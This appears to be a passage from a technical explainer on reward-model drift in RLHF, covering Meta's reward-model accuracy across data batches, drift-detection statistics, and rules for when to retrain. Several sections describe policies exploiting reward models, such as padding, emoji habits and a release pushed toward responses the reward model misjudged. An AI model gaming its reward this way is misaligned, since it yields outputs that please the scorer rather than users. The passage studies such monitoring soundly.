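Training hardly seems to have improved accuracy on single labels, but it added about four points on unanimous labels. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, did gain 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels, so Nie and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that single labels are too noisy to distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Single labels make an improvement look smaller, but a larger sample can still detect it. When two judges agree 66% of the time, three are unanimous on about half of the pairs, so a four-point gain on those pairs and none on the rest is a two-point gain overall.

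For training, one label per pair worked as well as unanimous labels, though Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that depend on factual precision. A developer can therefore save the extra judges for audits. In the table's first row, the same model scored 59.0% or 66.8% depending only on which labels the researchers counted. A developer who tested on unanimous labels last year and on single labels this year could see an eight-point loss without any drift.

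### Four reward models and four batches at Meta

Nie and colleagues also published an unusually detailed record of reward models losing accuracy in real use. Between September and December 2024 they trained four successive reward models for Meta's chat characters, each on all the preference data collected so far. They then tested every model on every batch, including batches that it had never seen. In the static data, annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation:

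| Reward model | Sept. batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

In the interactive data, annotators chatted with a character and judged its responses turn by turn:

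| Reward model | Sept. batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 65.0% |

On static data, the September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on the next one, less than a month later. On interactive data, it fell from 60.8% to chance (50%).

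Accuracy fell on the first new batch and then stayed about the same. The September model did about as well on the December batch as on the October one, and the October model scored 55.7% one batch ahead and 55.5% two batches ahead. Nie and colleagues give no batch sizes or error bars, but a 15-point fall would be more than three standard errors even with 200 test pairs per batch. The difference between 55.8% and 57.5% could easily be chance even with 1,000 pairs. The interactive figures are little help in judging whether the loss grows with time, because a model at 50% can hardly get worse. The static figures suggest that a reward model's accuracy depended on whether it had trained on the batch in question, and that its age in months was a poor guide.

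Once a reward model had trained on a new batch, it scored 72% to 74% on the static part of that batch. Those pairs were therefore about as predictable as the old ones, so smaller differences between the paired responses can't explain the fall in accuracy.

Reversed preferences are an unlikely explanation too. If people had started to prefer the kinds of responses they used to reject, the later models would have trained on contradictory labels and should have got worse on the old batches. Instead, the December model scored 74.2% on September's static data, slightly better than the September model. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the later models had also trained on the old batches. If September's responses were recognisably different from December's, a model could have learned different preferences for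 each.

Output shift fits the pattern better. Meta released a new version of the policy before each batch, and the average response went from 55 tokens (word fragments) in the September version to 45, then 51, then 50. Length changed least between the last two versions, and accuracy also fell least then, with the November model dropping from 72.5% to 61.9% on static data. But there were only three version changes, and the November model had also trained on more varied data than earlier models.

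Much else changed during those months. Characters began to generate images on request in September and without being asked soon afterwards, which probably changed what users asked for. The questions put to annotators also changed, although the guidelines stayed stable. Annotators didn't always compare two responses from the latest policy, because some alternatives came from a pool of models and others from prompts that rewrote a response. Nie and colleagues didn't vary the policy, the prompts and the judges separately, so we can't tell from their table how much each contributed.

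A fall this sudden could also occur if the test pairs in a batch shared conversations, characters or annotators with its training pairs. The reward model could then have learned quirks of that batch, which would raise its score only on that batch. A developer can guard against this by holding out whole conversations and annotators. Splitting each batch by date would also help distinguish the two causes, because gradual drift should lower accuracy from week to week within a batch, while batch-specific quirks should lower it only at the boundary between batches.

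Meta could have tested for preference change by having December's annotators relabel a random sample of September's pairs. If the September model had still matched about 72% of the new labels, changed preferences could not have been the main cause of its fall to 57.5% on December's pairs.

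## Detecting drift between rounds of labelling

Fresh labels take time to collect, and a policy can change a lot between two rounds of labelling. In the meantime, a developer can watch signals that need no new labels:

| Signal | What the developer compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | two policies' probabilities for the same answers | whether the reward model still works on the new answers |
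| PSI on scores | the spread of scores then and now | whether higher scores mean better answers |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | two sets of answers or scores, as whole distributions | which answer got which score |
| Classifier | old and new answers | whether the difference matters |
| Disagreement | several reward models' scores for one answer | errors that all the models share |
| Surface features | length, emoji, lists, stock phrases | anything that nobody thought to count |

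All of these signals come from prompts, answers and existing models' outputs, so none of them can detect preference change on unchanged answers.

### How far the answers have moved

Monitoring KL divergence takes almost no extra work, because developers already calculate it for the penalty during training. That calculation uses the starting policy as its reference, but whichever policy wrote the labelled answers is a better reference for monitoring.

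A KL limit that suited one reward model may be too strict or too loose for its successor. In experiments with a gold reward model, Wolf and colleagues found that policies from the first round of RLHF had negative gold scores beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Beyond the same point, policies trained in later rounds, on retrained reward models, still had positive gold scores.

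The PSI is harder to interpret for reward models than for scorecards, because training is designed to raise reward scores. If the average score rises from 0 to 1 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the PSI is close to 1, whether or not the answers have improved. That is about four times the level at which a bank would consider rebuilding a scorecard.

A developer can use the PSI to detect changes in the prompts by keeping the policy fixed. If a saved copy of the old policy answers this month's prompts and its scores differ from last year's, the prompts must have changed, since the policy and the reward model haven't.

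A developer can also train a classifier to distinguish old answers from new ones, using half of the answers for training and the other half for testing. An accuracy of 50% on the test half would mean the classifier can't tell them apart, while classifying 560 of 1,000 correctly would be 3.8 standard deviations above chance. The answers it most confidently labels as new are good candidates for human labelling. But a classifier can reach 95% accuracy just because the new policy opens every answer with "Certainly!", which may not affect the reward model at all.

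The developer already knows that the policy changes during RLHF, and any of these methods will detect the change given enough answers. A useful alarm threshold therefore depends on how large a change has reduced the reward model's accuracy in earlier audits with human labels.

### Mismatches that average scores hide

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole distributions. It starts from a measure of similarity between two values, which is commonly

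similarity(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2)

This is 1 when the values are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. To compare answers instead of scores, a developer can first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.

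Wolf and colleagues used MMD to compare the scores that a proxy and a gold reward model gave to the same answers. Researchers normally compare the two models' average scores, but averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring answers, and those differences matter most for training. Every 300 training steps, Wolf and colleagues had the policy answer 2,000 held-out instructions. They rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, because adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which policy scores best.

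Suppose the proxy gives half of the answers a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model gives one answer in five a score of 2 and the rest −0.5. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The average similarity is 0.568 within the proxy's scores, 0.694 within the gold model's and 0.545 between them, so MMD² is 0.17. It is above zero because only the gold model scores a few answers far above the rest.

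In the experiments, the gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Within each of the four rounds, however, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the fastest rise in the first round. Part of the mismatch therefore remained even where the averages had moved closer together.

A low MMD is much weaker evidence than a high one. If the gold model scores three answers 1, 0 and −1 and the proxy scores them −1, 0 and 1, the two distributions are identical even though the proxy ranks the answers in reverse. Measuring the share of pairs that both models rank the same way would reveal the reversal. Wolf and colleagues' measure also requires gold scores. Human labels record only which answer won, so a company without a gold model can't calculate it.

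### A two-sample test step by step

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a permutation test, which needs few assumptions. Adapted to a policy's answers, it works like this:

1. Take N old answers and N new ones, and record the same features for each, such as length and number of emoji. Divide each feature by its standard deviation.
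2. For each feature, take the absolute difference between the two groups' averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
3. Shuffle all 2N answers, deal them into two groups of N, and calculate S again.
4. Repeat step 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Count the real split as one of the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real split.

With one feature and very few answers, a developer can check every split by hand. Suppose three old answers have 40, 50 and 60 words and three new ones have 70, 80 and 90, so the averages differ by 30. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference of 30. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, even though every new answer is longer than every old one. With four answers per group, the lowest possible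 p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. If several answers come from the same conversation, the developer should shuffle whole conversations rather than single answers.

Chauvin and colleagues built a test to detect whether a company has changed the language model behind its paid service. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token in the model's response to the letter "x", rather than surface features of the text. They evaluated the test on 290 altered versions of five small models, some altered by a single step of extra training. They scored each method by the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915, a test using algebra questions scored 0.878, and an MMD test on the text of the answers scored 0.670. Each test used ten samples per prompt, so the MMD test might do better with more,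 but its low score is a reason not to treat unchanged text statistics as proof that the model is unchanged.

Such tests are useful to a developer who rents another company's model as a judge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and that they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Their newer method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model changes which word is more likely. It needs only the output text, and they tried it on 131 live services. Like the earlier method, it detects that a model has changed, but not whether the model has become a worse judge.

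### Disagreement among reward models

If several reward models score the same answer very differently, the answer is probably unlike those in their training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of scores from models trained on different parts of the data or from different random starting points. If three models score one answer 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and another 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0, both answers average 1.1, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.73. Only the gaps between a model's scores matter, so it is safer to compare the gap each model gives between two answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, a constant that one model adds to all its scores for that prompt would look like disagreement.

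The weakness of this alarm is that reward models can all be wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent, then with J models:

- variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / J
- expected disagreement (as a variance) = own variance × (J − 1)/J

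Models that disagree more can have a more accurate average score. If the errors of four models have a shared variance of 0.9 and an own variance of 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.075 and the variance of the average score's error is 0.925. If the models share no error and each has an own variance of 1, the expected disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.75, but the variance of the average score's error is only 0.25.

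No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every model overrates padded answers by 0.5. The scores would be the same if padding really made answers better by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these two situations apart requires evidence from outside the models, such as human labels, or additional assumptions.

In practice, reward models seem to share much of their error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. But they measured error against another learned judge, and they prove that noise in such a judge is indistinguishable from shared error, so the true number may be higher than 1.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a likely cause: developers often fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base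 model. Adding more of them then brings the average closer to their common bias.

Using models from different developers may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy on the average verdict of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on maths problems rose at first and then declined, while the average reward kept rising. This is evidence against trusting the average of several judges, though not directly against using their disagreement as a warning. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found only a weak relation between uncertainty estimates based on disagreement and a reward model's errors. High disagreement is a good reason to collect labels, but they may still be needed when the judges agree.

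### Counts of surface features

Counting surface features is crude, but the results are easy to understand. At Meta, Nie and colleagues track features such as response length, formatting, emoji and phrases like "I feel like...". They compare how common each feature is in preferred and rejected responses to help identify habits that the reward model might learn to favour. They also count the features in the policy's responses after each stage of training. Such counts can reveal gross failures, such as the one in the creative-writing runs described earlier, where counting repeated openings would have been enough to show that 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line.

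A rising count doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per response over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating earlier turns in the conversation. Even with the emoji removed, the reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with them.

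### Why daily tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the developer runs it. If nothing changes and the developer tests new data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within a month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the developer can expect about 18 false alarms.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) sets out the usual ways to judge a continuous monitor. The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm, which is 20 days for the daily test. The false-alarm probability is the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. Methods that limit the false-alarm probability often have longer detection delays.

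One remedy is to run each daily test at a much stricter significance level, such as 0.05/365. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, but it misses small changes because each test uses only that day's data.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services hourly for more than four months. They flagged a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. This left 37 suspected changes. They had asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or how many other changes the high threshold missed.

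### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time. It can monitor the reward model's accuracy directly if the developer collects a small, steady supply of labels on the current policy's answers, say 50 a day.

Suppose the reward model's accuracy was 72% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 62%. Each wrong prediction is more likely after the fall, so it adds ln(0.38/0.28) = 0.305 to the sum. Each right prediction subtracts 0.150, because ln(0.62/0.72) = −0.150. Whenever the sum would drop below zero, the developer sets it back to zero:

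| Label | Prediction | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.150 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | +0.305 | 0.305 |
| 3 | right | −0.150 | 0.155 |
| 4 | right | −0.150 | 0.005 |
| 5 | right | −0.150 | 0 |
| 6 | wrong | +0.305 | 0.305 |
| 7 | wrong | +0.305 | 0.610 |
| 8 | right | −0.150 | 0.460 |
| 9 | wrong | +0.305 | 0.765 |
| 10 | wrong | +0.305 | 1.070 |

The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a level the developer chose in advance. With a level of 4.5, a standard approximation predicts that the chart will raise a false alarm about once every 5,000 labels, or every 100 days at 50 labels a day. After a real fall to 62%, the alarm comes after about 160 labels on average, or a little over three days, so the ten labels in the table are far fewer than the chart usually needs.

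The chart is sensitive to errors in the starting figure. If the reward model's true accuracy had been 70% from the start, false alarms would be more than three times as frequent. An initial test on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so an error of that size is quite possible. As with any accuracy figure, an alarm can also mean that the answers have become closer in quality, so the developer still needs the rate of agreement between human labellers to interpret it.

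These figures assume independent labels. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later messages in a stream of conversations depend on earlier ones, so it may be more relevant to look for changes in each new observation given the past. *E-detectors* (2022) develops CUSUM-type methods that guarantee a minimum average run length even without independence, provided the evidence measure remains a fair bet given the past. Such guarantees are cautious, since at an alarm level of 4.5 the guaranteed minimum would be e^4.5, or about 90 labels, compared with the estimated 5,000.

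### What test martingales guarantee

A test martingale measures evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that something has changed. In the same example, the gambler's capital is multiplied by 0.62/0.72 = 0.861 after each right prediction and by 0.38/0.28 = 1.357 after each wrong one. If accuracy is still 72%, the expected multiplier is 0.72 × 0.861 + 0.28 × 1.357 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. After the ten labels in the table, the capital is 2.2.

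By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that such a gambler's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A developer who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how often they check.

The drawback is that the capital shrinks while nothing changes. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain that a martingale can then take a long time to recover. In the example, after 1,000 labels with accuracy at 72%, the capital is typically around e^(−22). If accuracy then falls to 62%, the capital takes about 950 labels to return to its starting value of 1 and another 200 to reach 100. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee and limits only how often false alarms occur. *Conformal Anomaly Detection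 in Python* (2026) describes another solution that spreads the bets over several restarts and keeps the lifetime guarantee.

Vovk and colleagues tested martingales on predictions of wine quality by training models on white wines and then switching to red ones. When they bet on a neural network's errors, which requires knowing the true quality, the alarm typically came after 55 red wines. With another type of model and a different measure of error, it took 720. The quickest alarm took 29 wines and came from betting on each wine's distance from the nearest one in the training data, which doesn't require knowing quality. But this method would also raise an alarm over unfamiliar wines whose quality the model predicted well.

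Martingales of this type can also miss harmful shifts. In one experiment in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of 50 such martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. A general test for change therefore can't replace monitoring accuracy.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the betting method to language models. An old and a new model answer the same prompts, and a program scores the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches to distinguish old scores from new, then bets on the next batch. The researchers removed the safety training from three models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the smallest changes to one of the models, and its false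 alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The test also has a tolerance, which divides the capital by a fixed amount at each bet so that it grows only if the change is large enough. For translation, the tolerance was set to the difference that a new prompting style made. The test then detected a switch to a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs, after only 100 samples. If a developer ran this test on reward scores, it would likewise raise an alarm when training succeeded.

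### Meta's version 12

Meta released version 12 of the model behind its chat characters in November 2024 despite such a warning. Nie and colleagues compare two versions of the model by giving both the same prompts and counting how often a reward model scores the new version's response higher. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% with a reward model for user traffic, the highest they had recorded, but only 43.7% with a reward model for internal traffic.

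Meta then tested the version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used them, rose by a negligible 0.05%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses on which the user-traffic reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and set a ceiling of 65% and a target of 60%.

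The results for all eight versions after the public launch give limited support for that ceiling:

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
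| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14, which were among the most successful, also had win rates above 65% on user traffic. Excluding version 12, versions with higher win rates on user traffic almost always had larger gains in breadth (rank correlation 0.93). A strict ceiling would have ruled out the two versions with the largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%. Elsewhere they give the limit as 70%, which only version 12 exceeded.

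The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But Nie and colleagues had only one failure to learn from. A metric unrelated to the failure would still have a one-in-eight chance of being highest for version 12, and they track dozens of metrics. The failure was also small, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.6% to −0.2% for the change in depth.

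It is also unclear why version 12 failed. Nie and colleagues mention excessive emoji, but their own figures show emoji in 16.7% of version 12's responses and 20.2% of those from version 10, which did well. They also cite version 12 as a reason not to train directly on predictions of user signals such as thumbs-up clicks, which suggests they had tried it. If so, the failure may be stronger evidence of a problem with those signals than with high win rates in general. Meta's second reward model for user traffic, which takes both responses as input together, gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%, so it would have been little help as an independent check.

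Asking people to compare versions 11 and 12 would have been a better check, but Meta reports such comparisons only up to version 7. Because people disree about which response is better, even a perfect reward model would give a win rate further from 50% than human comparisons would. If people split 69 to 31 on every pair and the reward model's 70.7% win rate for version 12 were correct, people would choose version 12 about 58% of the time. About 300 human comparisons would have given Meta an 80% chance of distinguishing 58% from 50%, before any user saw the new version.

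## Deciding when to retrain

Retraining a reward model costs money for labels, computing and checks. If developers delay it, the policy keeps learning from a reward model that has become less accurate. Developers can retrain on fixed dates, when a test detects drift, or when the policy differs by a set amount from the one that generated the labelled answers.

### Calendars, alarms and movement limits

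| Rule | When to retrain | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | every T weeks | prompt shift, gradual preference change | the policy can move a long way between two dates |
| Alarm | when a test detects a change | large, sudden changes | false alarms and missed changes |
| Movement limit | when the policy's KL divergence reaches a set value | output shift | ignores changes in users and their preferences |

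Prompt shift and preference change continue whether or not anyone trains the policy, so retraining the reward model on a fixed schedule suits them. A schedule needs no drift test, and annotators know when their next batch is due. But if a developer retrains the reward model monthly and trains the policy heavily in the first week, the reward model may score the policy's answers inaccurately for the next three weeks. In a month with little drift, the developer pays for labels it didn't need.

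Alarms suit sudden changes, but developers cause many of these themselves and don't need a statistical test to detect them, as when a company rewrites its labelling guidelines or adds image generation. Alarms are more useful for changes that nobody announced, such as a news event that brings many unfamiliar requests. They can miss gradual drift, and an alarm based only on prompts and answers can't detect preference change at all. Even a correct alarm doesn't establish that retraining would help. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about forecasting models and describes a trigger that learns from past cases which patterns of error came before a further decline.

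For output shift, the natural rule is to retrain the reward model once the policy has moved a set distance, measured by KL divergence. Suppose audits of several checkpoints find that the reward model is 71% accurate at a KL divergence of 10 nats, 69% at 20 and 60% at 40. A limit of about 20 nats would be reasonable. If the policy reached 10 nats after 200 steps and KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the policy will reach 20 nats at about step 280 and 40 at step 400. Retraining 120 steps late could therefore lower accuracy from 69% to 60%.

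Theory is little help in choosing the limit. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports collecting labels closer to the current policy, but derives no rule for how many to collect. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that the limit may also need changing after each retraining. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the policy moved further from its start after changes that lowered the reward for something the policy did often. A developer who retrains a reward model to stop favouring bulleted lists might therefore reach the next limit sooner than usual.

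### A simple cost model

To choose an interval for a calendar, a developer can compare the cost of retraining with the harm from waiting. Suppose that the harm is zero just after retraining and then grows steadily by a each week. After t weeks it is at per week. Over a cycle of T weeks it adds up to aT²/2, and one retraining costs C. Dividing the total by T gives the average weekly cost:

average cost = aT/2 + C/T

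The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. The sum is lowest where its derivative, a/2 − C/T², is zero, so

best T = √(2C/a)

Suppose that retraining costs $40,000, that the reward model loses one point of accuracy a week, and that each lost point does $5,000 of harm a week. In thousands of dollars, C = 40 and a = 5, so the best interval is √16, or four weeks:

| Interval | Harm per week | Retraining per week | Total |
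|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 2 weeks | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 weeks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 weeks | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 16 weeks | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

(Shops can use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time.)

C should include everything that retraining triggers, which may include another policy training run and another round of release tests. The harm should include only what retraining would remove. If even a newly trained reward model makes mistakes that cost $30,000 a week, those mistakes add the same amount to every row and don't affect the choice.

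Nobody can say exactly how much money a point of reward model accuracy is worth, but a rough estimate of this value, a, is good enough. Retraining twice or half as often as is ideal raises the total cost by only 25%. Because the ideal frequency depends on the square root of a, a developer would have to misjudge a by a factor of four to be that far off.

The model can also help decide when to stop retraining. If a product has H weeks left before its replacement, one more retraining halfway through saves aH²/4. With these numbers, that exceeds the $40,000 cost only if more than about 5.7 weeks remain. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) prove a looser bound in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that doesn't require harm to grow steadily. Here, that bound rules out retraining when three weeks or fewer remain.

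### When accuracy drops in one step

The harm from an outdated reward model may not grow steadily. At Meta, the accuracy of two reward models fell on the first batch of new data and then stayed about the same.

Suppose that accuracy drops suddenly about once every 12 weeks, at unpredictable times, and that each drop costs 60 a week (still in thousands of dollars) until the developer retrains. If the harm from successive drops adds up, the expected harm from a reward model that is t weeks old is 60 × t/12 = 5t a week. This is the same rate as before, so a developer who retrains on a fixed schedule should still retrain every four weeks, at an average cost of 20 a week.

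Retraining in response to an alarm can work much better than retraining on a calendar. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm came a little over three days after accuracy fell. If the developer retrains half a week after each drop, the drop adds 60 × 0.5 = 30 in harm and 40 in retraining. Spread over 12 weeks, that is about 5.8 a week, less than a third of the total for the calendar. If the drops come from the developer's own releases, retraining after each release gives the same result without an alarm.

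The advantage depends on drops being large and rare. With a small drop of 5 every week, the expected harm is unchanged for a developer who retrains on a fixed schedule, but a developer who retrains half a week after every drop loses 42.5 a week.

### Late labels and false alarms

Now suppose that two weeks pass between collecting the labels and deploying the new reward model. Each new model is then two weeks out of date on its first day, so with steady drift its harm starts at 10 a week. The delay adds 10 to the weekly cost whatever the interval, so the best interval is still four weeks, but the total rises from 20 to 30. Cutting the delay to one week would save 5 a week, as much as moving from an eight-week interval to a four-week one.

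When drops are sudden, the same delay raises the alarm rule's cost from 5.8 to 15.8. If the labels used for monitoring also arrive two weeks late, the alarm comes two weeks later and the cost rises to 25.8. The calendar rule doesn't use those labels, so its cost stays at 30 and the alarm rule loses most of its advantage.

When retraining takes longer than the scheduled interval, some retrainings are also skipped. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a schedule that called for retraining every 500 steps when each retraining took 520. No retraining could begin until the previous one had finished, so every second one was skipped and only about ten of the 20 allowed retrainings took place. A team that plans to retrain every four weeks but needs five to finish would retrain every eight.

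False alarms can also cancel out the savings. The CUSUM chart raised one about every 100 days, which adds 2.8 a week to the alarm rule's total if each leads to retraining. An ordinary daily test at the 5% level raises one every 20 days and adds 14 a week. Without late labels, that brings the total from 5.8 to 19.8, practically the same as the calendar schedule's.

After an alarm, the developer should therefore audit the reward model with fresh human labels before any retraining. If an audit costs 4 and takes half a week, the daily test's total falls to about 10, including the extra harm done while the developer waits for the results.

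The developer has another chance to stop after training a new reward model but before starting an expensive policy run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* recommends sampling about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and new reward models. The developer then calculates the covariance between each behaviour of interest and the change in score, which is the new score minus the old one. Suppose four answers to one prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and their scores change by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The covariance is −25, so the new reward model should push the policy towards shorter answers. If the covariance is near zero for every behaviour of interest, the developer has less reason to retrain the policy now.

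A short trial run is a poor substitute for this calculation. A 30-step run gave the wrong ranking of effects for some changes that reduced the reward for something the policy did often.

### Studies of retraining rules

Researchers have compared retraining rules on many kinds of deployed model, though apparently not on reward models. They disagree about whether it works better to retrain on a fixed schedule or when monitoring raises an alarm.

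Dasari found in favour of calendars after 3,933 simulated runs with simple linear classifiers. Each rule could use at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger reacted when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN, a test for whether the error rate has changed. These are the average accuracies after the drift began, on artificial data with models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

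| Rule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The triggers' lead under recurring drift, where the data switched back and forth between two patterns, could be due to chance. ADWIN often missed gradual drift and left much of its retraining budget unused. When retraining was quick, the error threshold used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift began and had none left afterwards. Slower retraining raised its accuracy after sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delays stopped it from using up its retrainings so early.

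This is better evidence against a badly set threshold than against triggers in general. The threshold was a 27% error rate over the last 200 predictions, and the normal error rate was about 24%. With only 200 predictions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so chance alone would often push the rate over the threshold.

*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for a trigger that avoids this problem. The trigger keeps a running total that rises by 0.9 with each update and falls by 0.1 at each step without one. The higher the total, the worse the model's recent losses must be to justify another update, so early false alarms can't use up all the allowed updates. The trigger and the calendar could each update the model at one step in ten on average. The trigger had the higher average accuracy in all eight of the main comparisons, which used image classifiers.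 When drift came in random bursts, accuracy on one dataset was 73.0% with the trigger and 55.3% with the calendar. When drift came in slow waves on another dataset, it was 65.0% with the trigger and 63.5% with the calendar. As in the cost model, the trigger's advantage was largest when changes were abrupt.

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Mahadevan and Mathioudakis included the cost of retraining in the rule for when to retrain. They used past data to tune two rules, one that retrains on a calendar and one that retrains when the estimated harm from keeping the old model passes a threshold. They then compared each with the cheapest schedule in hindsight. The threshold came closer than the calendar in seven of nine settings. On predictions of flight delays the two were about equal, at 6% and 5% above the cheapest schedule's cost, while ADWIN was 86% above it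 and never retraining was 141% above.

Retraining at every sign of drift can reduce accuracy, as it did on one of their artificial datasets. The incoming data kept changing, but the questions the model had to answer stayed the same. A model that was never updated answered nearly all of them correctly. Using ADWIN to decide when to retrain led to about 32 retrainings, and accuracy fell to 93%. A reward model could lose accuracy in the same way if its developer kept replacing its training data with examples from fashionable topics that the policy rarely encounters.

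Regol and colleagues forecast the accuracy of both the current model and models that don't exist yet, then choose between retraining and waiting by minimising

cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

where α is the price of one retraining in units of error. Averaged over a range of prices, their method cost less than a tuned calendar on all seven datasets, by between 2% and 19%. It beat every rival on six. They also found that misjudging α made little difference. On electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight had 5.6 retrainings on average when retraining was cheap and none when it was expensive. ADWIN averaged one in both cases, because it takes no account of the price. Their method did better but was still too cautious when retraining was cheap, with 2.5.

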